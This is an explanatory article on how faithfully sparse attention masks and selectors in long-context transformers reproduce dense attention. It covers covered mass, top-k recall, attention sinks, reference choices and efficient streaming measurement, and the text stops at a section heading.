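# Measuring how faithfully sparse attention estimates recover dense attention in long sequences

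## What dense attention computes and what a sparse mask leaves out

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represents each token as a vector of numbers, and updates those vectors layer by layer. Attention is the step in each layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, dense attention computes a weight for every token it can draw information from, which in a language model means itself and all the tokens before it.

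The number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length makes attention take about four times as much computation. *MInference 1.0* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters took 30 minutes to process a prompt of one million tokens on a single A100 graphics processor. Attention took up more than 90% of that time.

Sparse attention reduces computation by keeping only some of the links between tokens. Interpretability researchers also drop links, because a short list is easier to inspect than a grid with billions of entries. Both uses require measuring how much of the dense computation the remaining links preserve.

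### One query

A layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. For every token, a head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head uses queries and keys only for matching, while the values hold the content it moves between tokens.

Take a single query $q$, with keys $k_1, \dots, k_n$ and values $v_1, \dots, v_n$ from the visible tokens. Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, write the whole computation in three short formulas:

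$$s_j = \frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} e^{s_m}}, \qquad o = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j v_j$$

The score $s_j$ is the dot product of the query with key $j$, divided by the square root of $d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head output $o$ is the weighted average of the values. Because the softmax uses an exponential, a key that scores 3 points higher than another gets about 20 times as much weight.

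The formulas come from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which also explains the square root. Dot products of vectors with many dimensions tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax to extremes where training stalls. To stop a token from drawing on later tokens, the paper sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Sparse attention uses the same method to exclude the tokens it skips.

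### From the head output to the running state

The head output is shorter than the token's vector. In the original transformer, it had 64 entries and the token's vector had 512. An output matrix maps the head output back to full width, and the layer adds the result to the token's vector. Every later layer takes its input from this vector, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream.

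Vaswani and colleagues described the step as joining the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplying once by a large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that one can cut this matrix into one block per head and get the same result. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use that form too. With $x_i$ for the running state of token $i$ and $h$ for the head, the update is

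$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + \sum_{h} o_i^{h}\, W_O^{h}$$

Each head in a layer adds its own vector independently of the others, so you can sparsify one head, leave the rest dense, and look at the difference.

Elhage and colleagues also show algebraically that where a head reads is separable from what it moves. Queries and keys determine the attention weights, while values and the output matrix determine what information reaches the destination token. The weights are easy to inspect when plotted as a grid, but *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the value path as "the opaque half" of attention.

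A sparse mask concerns only the attention weights, but a key's effect on the output also depends on its value vector. A key with a large weight can add almost nothing if its value vector is short or cancels against other values. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) ranked tokens by raw attention weight and by measures that also count the length and direction of the values, then removed tokens from the top or bottom of each ranking in four language models. Raw weight was the worst guide to how much the removals would harm the model's predictions. The texts were at most 512 tokens long, so the size of the gap between raw weight and the other measures is less certain in long contexts.

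### Masks, selectors and budgets

A sparse mask is a grid of ones and zeros with a row for each query and a column for each key. A one keeps the link and a zero drops it. Jiang and colleagues write the mask $M$ directly into the softmax:

$$A(M) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} - c\,(1 - M)\right)$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ stack all queries and keys, and $c$ is a large number such as 100,000. A dropped link gets such a low score that its weight is nearly zero.

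The softmax still makes the remaining weights sum to one, so the kept keys absorb what the dropped keys used to hold. This is renormalisation. If $S$ is the set of keys that a mask keeps for one query, the new weights and the new head output are

$$\hat p_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_{m \in S} p_m} \ \text{ for } j \in S, \qquad \hat o = \sum_{j \in S} \hat p_j v_j$$

The weights on the kept keys are all scaled by the same factor, so their proportions to one another don't change. Not every experiment rescales the weights. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed a token, they set its value to zero and left the other weights alone, which generally gives a different output for the same kept keys. A published error figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method the experiment used.

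The selector is the procedure that chooses the links, and its budget is the number or share of keys it may keep per query. Papers often report the share left out instead. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines sparsity as the share of links that the method does not compute, so a sparsity of 0.9 means a budget of one tenth. Some selectors have no fixed budget. Top-p selection keeps the smallest set of keys whose weights reach a target, say 90% of the total, so it keeps few keys for a focused head and many for a diffuse one. *SPARTA* (2026) points out that a fixed k can fetch too many keys for a focused head and discard useful context for a diffuse one.

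Selectors differ in the shapes they can draw on the grid:

- A window plus first tokens keeps the most recent tokens for each query, along with a handful from the very start of the text.
- Block masks divide the grid into tiles, often 64 by 64, and keep or drop each tile whole.
- Vertical lines keep a chosen key for all later queries, which suits tokens that draw weight from any distance.
- Diagonal lines, or slashes, keep whatever lies at a fixed distance behind each query.
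- Per-query top-k picks the k best-scoring keys separately for every query.

Vertical and diagonal lines usually occur together, and *VSPrefill* (2026) treats the pair as a widespread pattern in long-context models. Per-query top-k is the most precise shape, but it is the hardest to run fast because graphics processors handle scattered memory access badly.

A window needs no information about the text, but most other selectors have to estimate where the attention weight will fall, using less computation than dense attention would. Jiang and colleagues estimate vertical and diagonal lines from the last 64 queries of the prompt, and blocks from averaged queries and keys. DeepSeek trains a small "lightning indexer" that scores every token with little computation before a top-k step. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) classes this as token-wise selection, rather than selection by block or by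 a pattern assigned to each head. It does seem necessary to make a new estimate for each text. In one test by Jiang and colleagues, the best 4,000 columns for a prompt of 128,000 tokens held 96.8% of the attention weight, but the same positions held only 83.7% on another prompt.

Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Kascade*, define oracle top-k as attention over the k keys with the largest dense weights. It is called an oracle because finding those keys takes the full softmax over all keys, so it saves no computation and serves only as a reference for judging estimates. They treat it as an upper bound on the accuracy that a top-k method can reach. The bound is exact for attention weight, since no other set of k keys can hold more. It is likely to hold for the head output but not guaranteed, because the ranking ignores the keys' values.

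### Attention sinks

A token's attention weight and its effect on the head output differ most often because of attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives much attention weight but adds little to the output. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, after a simple method failed badly. They ran Llama-2-13B over a book of 65,000 tokens with a window of the 1,024 most recent tokens. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent, it fell to 5.40. It was still only 5.60 when they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, which suggests that the tokens' position mattered far more than their content.

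Xiao and colleagues trace this to the softmax, which makes the weights sum to one even when no key matches the query. The surplus weight goes to the first tokens because they are visible to every later query. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation with a training experiment in which models of up to a billion parameters did not develop sinks when they used a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one. In ordinary models, Gu and colleagues found sinks in 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B and 77% in the older GPT2-XL, counting a head as having one if the first token drew more than 30% of the weight on average. They used sequences of 64 tokens, and the share tends to fall as sequences grow.

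The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the mismatch between a token's large attention weight and its small contribution to the output as the essential property of a sink. This mismatch is visible in the value vectors. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured the first token's value vector in five models and found that its median length was between 0.05 and 0.30 times that of a typical value vector in the same head.

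It is tempting to conclude that a mask can drop the sink for free. The perplexity of 5,158 says otherwise, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) contains algebra that helps to explain why. If the sink is key 1 and its value is roughly zero, then

$$o \;\approx\; (1 - p_1) \sum_{j \geq 2} \frac{p_j}{1 - p_1}\, v_j$$

The sum is ordinary attention over the other keys, renormalised without the sink, and the factor in front scales it. When the sink takes 95% of the weight, the head writes at a twentieth of full strength. If the sink is dropped and the remaining weights are renormalised, the head writes at full strength whether or not any of the other keys is relevant.

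Researchers disagree about whether a sink is idle. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that it actively suppresses information, because its value vector points against those of the other tokens. Mudarisov and colleagues also find an opposing direction, though a slight one, with cosines of about −0.1 to −0.2. Some sinks also have long value vectors, and these can dominate the head output, according to *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026). Checking the length of the value vector is therefore safer than assuming that a first token with a large attention weight contributes nothing.

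### Two purposes for a mask

Most sparse masks exist to make inference more efficient. Nawrot and colleagues list several in use, including sliding windows in OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 3, and vertical and diagonal lines in Qwen 2.5-1M. For this purpose, a mask only needs to preserve the model's answers, so one head can miss its key if another head makes up for it. Deshmukh and colleagues, for instance, find the exact top-k keys in a few layers, reuse them in the layers between, and judge the method by its speed and benchmark scores. Their feasibility test also relies on task scores. On a question-answering task, Llama-3.1-8B with oracle top-k matched its dense score while keeping a few percent of the tokens (2.5% in the paper's text, 5% in a figure caption).

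A mask can also serve as an explanation. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) proposes using sparse masks to trace long contexts. The mask then amounts to a claim about what a particular head attends to and does. A correct answer from the whole model is weak support for that claim, because another head can make up for the loss and hide the mask's error about the first. Speed hardly matters for this purpose. A mask that takes a full dense computation to find is useless for reducing the computation needed for inference, but it may still be an excellent explanation.

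Four kinds of score compare a sparse mask with dense attention. Top-k key recall counts how many of the heaviest keys the mask keeps, and covered mass is the total dense attention weight on the kept keys. Output error measures how much the mask changes the head's output, and task scores measure whether the model still answers well.

### A six-key example

A toy example, small enough to work by hand, shows how these scores can diverge. It has one head, one query and six keys, and each key's value vector has two entries.

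| Key | Dense weight | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | (0, 0) | attention sink |
| 2 | 0.15 | (1, 0) | ordinary token |
| 3 | 0.08 | (1, 0) | ordinary token |
| 4 | 0.07 | (0, 10) | needle |
| 5 | 0.05 | (1, 0) | ordinary token |
| 6 | 0.05 | (1, 0) | ordinary token |

The needle, key 4, is the one token with the fact the model needs, and the second entry of its value carries that fact. It contributes 0.07 × 10 = 0.70 to the second entry of the head output. Keys 2, 3, 5 and 6 together contribute 0.33 to the first entry, and the sink contributes nothing, so the dense output is (0.33, 0.70).

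The sink, key 1, still affects the length of the output. Without it, the other weights sum to 0.40, so renormalisation multiplies each of them by 2.5. The output becomes (0.825, 1.75), which points in the same direction as the dense output but is 2.5 times as long.

Now let the budget be three keys, and take three masks:

- A = {1, 2, 3} is the oracle top-3. It leaves out the needle, which misses third place by 0.01.
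- B = {1, 2, 4} gives up key 3 for the needle.
- C = {2, 3, 4} keeps the needle and both of the heavier ordinary tokens, and drops the sink.

The needle's value vector is ten times as long as an ordinary one, which exaggerates the difference. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the value vectors of non-sink tokens within a head have similar lengths, so a real needle would probably stand out more by its direction than by its length.

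## Setting up a fair comparison with dense attention

The toy example has one head, one query and known dense weights. In a real model, the person measuring has to decide what counts as the dense answer, which queries to score and how to average the results. These choices can change a score a great deal. For example, published figures differ on how much the top-k keys of adjacent layers overlap. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (Levy, 2026) reports an average overlap of 36%, *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 57%, and *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 70–100%. The three papers used different models and text lengths. *LongCat Sparse Attention* also ranked keys by dense attention weight, while the other two used the keys picked by a trained selector.

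### The reference

For a model trained with dense attention, the reference is the attention weights and head outputs from a dense run of the same model. That run also gives the oracle top-k, the k keys with the largest dense weights, which separates the error due to a small budget from the error due to a poor selector. If the oracle covers 0.90 of the attention weight and the selector's mask covers 0.85 with the same number of keys, the selector accounts for only 0.05 of the missing 0.15.

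Many recent models don't fit this scheme because their developers trained them with sparse attention. The best-documented case is *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), whose selector is the lightning indexer. For a token $t$ and an earlier token $s$, the indexer computes the score

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s\right)$$

The sum runs over the indexer's own small heads, whose queries $q$ and keys $k$ are separate from those of the main attention. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $w_{t,j}$ is the weight of indexer head $j$ for token $t$. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and all its heads share that selection. Each score takes little compute because the indexer has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers.

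DeepSeek added the indexer to a finished dense model and trained it in two stages. In the first, attention stayed dense and only the indexer's parameters could change. For each token, the developers summed the dense weights over all heads and rescaled the sums to total one. This gave a target distribution $p_t$, and the indexer's training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_t \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(I_t)\right)$$

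$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. This stage used 2.1 billion tokens. In the second stage, the developers switched on sparse selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, computing the indexer's loss over only the selected tokens.

The target pools all heads, so the indexer's ranking approximates their combined attention and may fit any single head badly. In the second stage, the loss gives no direct signal about a key that the indexer wrongly left out.

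After the second stage, the model has adapted to the selection, and it is debatable whether any dense behaviour remains to recover. Bai and colleagues write that such models have eliminated full attention. Researchers who build faster selectors for these models therefore use the indexer's exhaustive ranking as the reference. *AttentionIndex* (Park and Hwu, 2026) defines recall as the fraction of that exhaustive top-k that a faster method recovers. This is the right target for speeding up the indexer, but 95% recall against the indexer does not imply 95% against dense weights, so the indexer's agreement with dense attention needs to be measured separately.

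One can also switch off the selection and run a sparse-trained model densely, as Zan and colleagues did to analyse theirs. How meaningful the resulting attention weights are depends on the training. *SSA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained billion-parameter models with dense attention and with MoBA, which selects blocks, then ran both densely on a needle test. At 16,000 tokens, the dense-trained model found the needle 99% of the time and the MoBA model 5%. With its usual sparse attention, the MoBA model found it 18% of the time. Shen and colleagues suggest that dropped keys never compete in the softmax during training, so training does little to lower the scores of irrelevant keys.

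*DashAttention* (2026) reports the opposite for another sparse training method. When its models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters were run densely, their average scores on HELMET, a suite of long-context tasks, were within about a point of those of dense-trained models. A quick check is therefore to run the model densely on a few tasks first. If it fails them, its dense weights are a poor reference.

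*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) compares a sparse model with a matched, separately trained dense one over 3 trillion training tokens and finds nearly identical loss curves. This is good evidence that sparse training did little harm, but the dense model can't be used to score the sparse model's mask, because head 5 in one model need not do the same job as head 5 in the other. Levy avoided this problem by training an indexer on top of frozen Llama models, whose dense behaviour remained available for comparison. But the test sequences were only 500 to 1,500 tokens long, so the results are limited evidence about long contexts.

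### Inputs and units

A comparison can give both kinds of attention the same queries, keys and values, or it can let errors build up from layer to layer. Shen and colleagues do the first during training. At each layer, they compute both kinds of attention and compare the outputs, but pass on only the output of the kind in use. This isolates the effect of a single layer's mask. In a deployed model, however, the tenth layer receives inputs that nine sparse layers have already altered, so its queries and keys differ from those in the dense model, and even its oracle top-k may differ.

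Shared inputs are the natural choice for testing a claim about what one head does, because the claim concerns the head's response to a given input. A test of a claim about a working system has to let errors accumulate as they would in use. Some set-ups fall in between. Levy, for example, processed each prompt densely and used sparse attention only while generating text, which leaves the prompt's keys and values exact. A method tested this way will probably look better than one that is sparse throughout. Causal tests of a head also require choosing what to put in place of the dropped links.

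The unit of selection also affects the score. A mask that keeps a block of 64 tokens to get one useful key has kept 64 keys, so a fair comparison expands blocks into tokens before counting. Block recall and covered mass can also differ, and *MiniMax Sparse Attention* reports them separately. In the sparse layers of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the indexer ranks compressed entries, one for every four tokens, and each entry mixes information from eight. Such a layer has no weight for an individual distant token, so it has no token-level oracle. The smaller of the two V4 models also used dense attention for only the first trillion of its 32 trillion training tokens, so a dense reference is further from the final model than in V3.2.

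When several heads share one selection, it matters whether the average over heads comes before or after scoring. For covered mass, the mean is the same either way, because both are sums:

$$\sum_{j \in S} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} p_j^{h} \;=\; \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \in S} p_j^{h}$$

Averaging attention weights across heads before scoring hides differences between heads. If a shared mask covers 0.99 of the weight in 31 heads and 0.20 in the last one, the average is 0.97, and the bad head may be the one that retrieves facts. For top-k recall, the mean score can also change, because the top-k of the averaged weights may not match any individual head's top-k. Scoring each head separately and then averaging the scores avoids both problems.

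### Budgets and control masks

Two masks are comparable only if they keep a similar number of links, and papers count links in different ways. For example, the 512 entries that the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model selects stand for 2,048 tokens. Two-step selectors have a candidate budget for the first step and a smaller final budget. Park and Hwu compare methods at equal candidate budgets and also at nearly equal speed. Comparing at equal speed is better for claims about efficiency, while comparing at an equal number of links is better for claims about explanation. Queries near the start of a text can also inflate scores. With a budget of 2,048, every query with fewer than 2,048 visible keys gets a perfect score, which covers a quarter of all queries in a text of 8,192 tokens.

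Even with matched budgets, a score means little without controls. Three masks are enough for most purposes:

- **Random keys.** If a mask picks $k$ of $n$ keys at random, its expected recall and its expected covered mass are both $k/n$, whatever the weights look like.
- **A window plus first tokens.** This shows how much a mask can get from position alone.
- **Oracle top-k.** This sets the ceiling on covered mass for the budget.

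Comparing recall with a random control can change how we interpret a result. Park and Hwu tested HiSA, a selector that first picks blocks of neighbouring tokens and then ranks the roughly 8,000 keys inside them. Its recall of the indexer's top-k fell from 83.9% to 41.8% as texts grew from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens. Random candidates would have recovered about 50% at the end of the shorter text and 3% at the end of the longer one. HiSA misses many more keys in long texts, as Park and Hwu say, but it also beats chance by a much larger factor there, which recall alone doesn't show.

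The window control matters most for covered mass. In a dense LongCat model on texts of 8,192 tokens, Zan and colleagues found that the first tokens and the recent window held about 83% of the attention weight, and that one layer's top-k keys covered 93% of the weight in the next layer. Position alone therefore accounts for most of that 93%. Some of the remaining 10 percentage points may come from a larger key budget, since the window and first tokens take up only about half of the keys that their method normally keeps.

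### Averages and the queries that retrieve

Most queries in a long prompt are for routine steps such as continuing a word or a phrase, and only a few retrieve something from far back. If a mask covers 0.95 of the attention weight for every query in a 100,000-token prompt except the 50 tokens of the final question, where it covers none, the mean coverage over all queries is still 0.9495.

When Shen and colleagues limited their dense-trained model to 1,024 keys per query, its perplexity rose only from 15.13 to 15.67, but its accuracy on an 8,000-token needle test fell from 100% to 21%. Perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a text, while the needle test depends on a handful.

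The remedy is to score the answer-time queries separately. These are the tokens of the question and of the model's reply. Zan and colleagues did this in a case study with 88 question tokens, plotting a value for each query. Across four layers, the mask kept on average 56–66% of the dense top-k and covered 95–98% of the attention weight. However, the prompt had only about 6,000 tokens and the budget was 2,048, so a random mask would have kept about a third of the top-k. The coverage figures also use weights averaged over heads.

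For the remaining queries, quantiles are more informative than a mean, especially low ones such as the covered mass that 95% of queries exceed. The tail can be far from the average. In Levy's study of how selections change over time, 55% of the selected keys were new at each step on average, but the 95th percentile was 90%. It makes sense to report the worst heads in the same way, and to treat each prompt as one observation when estimating uncertainty, because neighbouring queries are far from independent.

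### Scoring 100,000 tokens without storing the matrix

A full attention matrix for 100,000 tokens has 10 billion entries. Stored as 16-bit numbers, they take up about 20 GB for one head and about 20 TB for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. Computing covered mass and output error doesn't require storing the full matrix.

Modern attention programs such as FlashAttention read the keys in tiles and discard each tile's scores after use. For every query, they keep the largest score so far, $m$, the running sum of $e^{s_j - m}$, and a running sum of the values with the same weights. When a tile contains a larger score, the program rescales both sums to the new maximum. At the end, dividing the second sum by the first gives the exact head output. Adding $m$ to the logarithm of the first sum gives the log-normaliser:

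$$L_{\text{all}} = \log \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}$$

Running the same program over only the kept keys $S$ gives the sparse output and a second log-normaliser, $L_S$. Covered mass follows directly, because it is the ratio of the two sums:

$$\text{covered mass} = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}} = \exp\left(L_S - L_{\text{all}}\right)$$

Two passes therefore give both the output error and the covered mass. Storing the log-normalisers takes one number per query, or 400 kB per head in 32-bit precision. They should stay in 32 bits because in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, representable numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, and rounding both log-normalisers could change the covered mass by up to 13%.

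The method also works when the keys are spread over several processors. If parts $A$ and $B$ each return an output and a log-normaliser, the exact combined result is

$$L = \log\left(e^{L_A} + e^{L_B}\right), \qquad o = e^{L_A - L}\, o_A + e^{L_B - L}\, o_B$$

Zan and colleagues use this rule to serve long contexts. *DeepSeek-V4* is an exception because it adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator of each head, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. The constant belongs in the head output calculation but not in $L_{\text{all}}$, because including it there would give even a mask that keeps every token a covered mass below one.

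Top-k recall takes more work because it requires identifying the heaviest keys. Many programs store all the scores and then sort them. In *StreamIndex*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) instead take the top-k within each tile and merge it into a running list. The result is exact, since a key in the overall top-k must also be in the top-k of its own tile. They built this for the lightning indexer, where storing the scores at 65,536 tokens would take 256 GB. With tiles, they reached a million tokens on synthetic data using 6.2 GB. *LiteTopK* (2026) combines scoring and selection more tightly by filtering out weak candidates as it computes the scores. The same approach works for dense attention because the softmax preserves the order of the scores.

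Jaber and Jaber also warn that standard software doesn't guarantee how it breaks ties, so one should compare the two top-k lists as sets, ignoring order. Rounding alone can also make a selector appear to miss keys. When Jaber and Jaber accumulated scores in 16 bits, the share of queries with a perfect match fell from 99.99% to 91.82%.

Streaming saves memory but not time, since it still computes every score. One layer of the million-token run took 31 seconds. Sampling queries reduces the computation for all three measurements. With 1,000 queries out of 100,000, it falls to about 1%, and the complete rows of scores fit into 400 MB per head. Computing the keys and values still requires a full pass over the text. A random sample of that size would include an average of only 0.5 tokens from a 50-token question, so the sample should always include every answer-time query. Extreme quantiles also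 need larger samples than means, because the lowest 1% of 1,000 queries is only ten queries.

### Why fidelity has to be measured

Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* that no fast selector can guarantee a small error on every input if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is roughly that no algorithm for a well-known family of logic puzzles can do much better than trying every combination. It is unproved, but most lower bounds of this kind rest on it. The result applies when the dimension of the key and query vectors grows like $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, and their entries grow like $\sqrt{\log n}$. If either grows more slowly, fast and very accurate algorithms already exist.

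Their main theorem is that no algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than $n^2$ by some fixed power of $n$ (for example, $n^{1.9}$) can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than giving the same trivial answer every time. If all values lie between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5 without any computation. For relative error, the trivial answer is zero, which has an error of 100%.

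The proof encodes a search problem as an attention computation. Given two lists of binary vectors, the task is to find a pair, one from each list, that is nearly as close as the closest such pair. Under the hypothesis, this takes about as long as checking all pairs. Haverbeck and colleagues encode one list as queries and the other as keys, so that close pairs get high scores. They then add dummy keys whose scores correspond to a chosen distance, and set the values so that the output measures how much weight goes to the real keys. For each query, the output is close to one if some key is nearer than that distance and close to zero otherwise. Even a crude approximation can tell these cases apart, so a fast approximation of attention would solve the search problem faster than the hypothesis allows.

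Two further theorems are closer to what selectors do. In the first, the guarantee remains impossible if each query must take much less than $n$ steps, even with any polynomial amount of preprocessing on the stored keys and values before the query arrives. The second concerns finding a small set of keys that holds a given share of the weight, when a single key is known to hold that much. This also cannot be guaranteed, so sharply focused attention does not by itself make the important key easy to find.

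These theorems concern the worst case and growth as $n$ increases. They don't show that any particular model at 100,000 tokens is hard to approximate, and Haverbeck and colleagues say that algorithms may still do well in practice or under assumptions about the input. The theorems also allow for methods that stay quadratic but reduce the computation in each step. The lightning indexer is one of these, since it scores every earlier token, but its accuracy comes from training and isn't guaranteed either. We therefore know a selector's fidelity only for the texts and lengths on which someone has measured it, and a good score on 16,000-token documents is weak evidence about 256,000-token ones.

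## Top-k key recall

Top-k key recall is the share of a head's heaviest keys that a mask keeps. If $T_k$ is the oracle top-k for one query and $S$ is the set of kept keys, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap T_k|}{k}$$

The dense weights serve only to rank the keys. Once $T_k$ is fixed, the score comes from comparing two lists of positions.

In the six-key example, mask A is the oracle top-3, so it scores 3/3 even though it is the only mask that omits the needle. Masks B and C each keep two of those three keys and score 2/3. They tie, although B omits a key with a weight of 0.08 and C omits the sink, which has a weight of 0.60.

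### Variants

Precision is the share of the mask's keys that belong to the oracle top-k. It has the same numerator as recall, but its denominator is the size of the mask, so the two are equal when the mask keeps exactly $k$ keys. The score can therefore go by either name in that case. *Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse Attention* (Xiu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls it "retrieval precision", and *Joint Subspace Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Decoding* (2026) calls it "oracle top-B recall".

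Recall and precision differ when a mask keeps more than $k$ keys, as block masks often do. Suppose we pair the six keys as {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, with total weights of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. A mask that keeps the two heaviest pairs has a recall of 3/3 and a precision of 3/4. It also keeps the needle, but only because the needle is paired with key 3.

Block-level recall is the share of the heaviest blocks that the mask keeps, which here is 2/2. It depends on how we rank the blocks. A block of 64 keys with weights of 0.001 each outranks a block with a single key of weight 0.05 if we rank by total weight, but not if we rank by largest weight. Some papers also pool blocks across layers before ranking them, which gives another score.

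Another variant lets the size of the reference set vary. The top-p set $T_p$ is the smallest set of keys that holds a share $p$ of the attention weight, and its recall is

$$\text{top-}p\text{ set recall} = \frac{|S \cap T_p|}{|T_p|}$$

With $p = 0.9$, the top-p set in the example is keys 1 to 4, which includes the needle. Each of the three masks keeps three of these four keys, so each scores 3/4.

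Other measures also have "recall" in their names. *Adamas* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls covered mass "attention mass recall". *LatentIndex* (2026) uses nearly the same name for covered mass divided by the mass of the oracle top-k.

Papers also differ in the reference they measure recall against. *LiteTopK* reports 100% recall of the keys that the model's own indexer would pick, the same reference as in the work by Park and Hwu. On a test with two needles, the accuracy of GLM-5.2 with LiteTopK fell from 96% on texts of 64,000–128,000 tokens to 63% on texts of 512,000 to a million. The original, slower program had the same drop. Perfect recall here means that the faster program picks the same keys as the original, but it doesn't measure whether those keys are good enough for the task.

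### Evidence that recall tracks accuracy

Xiu and colleagues tested directly whether recall matters by deliberately degrading the top-k set and checking how the answers changed. They used Llama-3-8B-ProLong-512k-Instruct, a model trained for long inputs, on the HELMET tasks at 128,000 tokens. The model processed each prompt with dense attention. During answer generation, they limited each head to 2,048 keys and set the share $p$ of these that came from the head's true top 2,048.

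Accuracy rose with $p$ and then levelled off. Xiu and colleagues plot this curve but don't say at what $p$ it flattens, so the study doesn't give a threshold for judging other selectors. They also don't specify which true keys they removed or what they replaced them with. If they removed keys at random, a head would lose its heaviest key 40% of the time at $p = 0.6$. A trained selector probably makes more of its mistakes near the cut-off, where the keys matter less, so the curve may overstate the harm from a real selector with the same recall.

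Xiu and colleagues also measured the lightning indexer in the experimental model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They compared the indexer's selection with the exact top-k of each attention head, using ten samples per dataset. The overlap, averaged over heads and generation steps, was about 60%. The model still did well on HELMET, which they attribute to its size. Other plausible explanations are that DeepSeek trained the model to work with this selection and that the missing 40% of keys may hold little attention weight.

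Song, Peng and colleagues (2026) write in *CSAttention* that accuracy "strongly correlates with Top-K recall", especially when the mask keeps very few keys. Their evidence is a plot for one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on four tasks from LongBench, a benchmark of long-document tasks such as question answering and summarisation. They give no correlation coefficient and don't explain how they varied recall. If they changed the number of keys kept, the extra keys could account for some of the gain in accuracy. Their main comparison covers three models and 14 LongBench datasets. On Llama, the five sparse methods average between 41.8 and 52.0 points, against 52.4 for dense attention. That spread would be a good test of the correlation, but they report only accuracy for this comparison.

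In *Adamas*, Yan and colleagues compare the selector of that name, which picks individual tokens using 2-bit codes for queries and keys, with Quest, an older selector that picks pages of 16 tokens. They ran LongChat-7b with dense attention on 115 examples from six LongBench datasets and let both selectors choose from the same queries and keys. In the table, top-p set recall uses $p = 0.9$. The task score is the plain average of the scores they report for the same model on the six datasets, where dense attention averages 39.6.

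| Budget | Adamas: covered mass | Adamas: set recall | Adamas: task score | Quest: covered mass | Quest: set recall | Quest: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 89.0% | 76.5% | 39.4 | 83.9% | 69.7% | 30.9 |
| 512 | 92.0% | 83.8% | 40.4 | 88.5% | 78.6% | 37.0 |
| 1,024 | 94.7% | 90.2% | 40.0 | 92.3% | 86.2% | 39.2 |
| 2,048 | 96.9% | 95.1% | 40.0 | 95.4% | 92.5% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 98.6% | 98.2% | 39.7 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 40.3 |

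Adamas passes 90% covered mass with 512 keys, and Quest does so with 1,024. Each needs twice as many keys to pass 90% set recall (1,024 for Adamas and 2,048 for Quest). Adamas ranks first on both measures at every budget.

Quest's task score rises with recall until recall reaches about 86%, then stays close to the dense score. Adamas is already close to the dense score at 76% recall. Quest with 512 keys has slightly higher set recall than Adamas with 256, and about the same covered mass, yet its task score is 2.4 points lower. Recall seems more useful for predicting how one selector will do at different budgets than for comparing two selectors. The comparison is loose because the recall figures come from a tenth of the examples under dense attention, while the task scores come from separate sparse runs.

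Even perfect top-k recall may not make the best use of a fixed key budget. *Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference* (2026) samples keys at random according to their attention weights, so keys with low weights can still be chosen, and the estimate of the head output is correct on average. With 64 draws, the method scored 95.9% on finding the most frequent words in a text, compared with 93.1% for exact top-64. On questions that require combining several facts, it scored 65.4% compared with 60.8%, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. The paper suggests that long-context tasks may depend on information outside the top-k keys, which exact top-k always drops.

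### How recall goes wrong

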